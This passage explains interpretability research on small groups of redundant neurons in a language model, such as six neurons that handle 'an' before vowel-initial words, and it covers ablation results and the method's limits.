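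3. Keeping the group while setting nearly all other neurons in those layers to zero changes it by at most 0.2.

The six neurons that favour words that start with a vowel after "an" did well in a broader test on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Keeping the six and setting nearly everything else in their layers to zero gave a median of 0.053.

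When each neuron can be removed on its own but the whole group cannot, as with this behaviour, the group is a better unit of analysis than the neuron. Other groups are larger, including one of 32 neurons for closing parentheses and one of 42 for multiplication. Finding out which neurons can replace one another is much harder in larger groups, because six neurons have only 64 combinations to test, while 42 have more than four trillion.

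The boundaries of the groups also depend on the method. At any one search setting, a neuron can belong to only one group, although it might take part in several mechanisms. The researchers changed activations only at the last position of each prompt, so they would miss a mechanism that reads two numbers at earlier positions and adds them at the end. They also found that the groups varied with the training text and the search settings. They warn that failing to find a group for a behaviour does not mean that no small group produces it.
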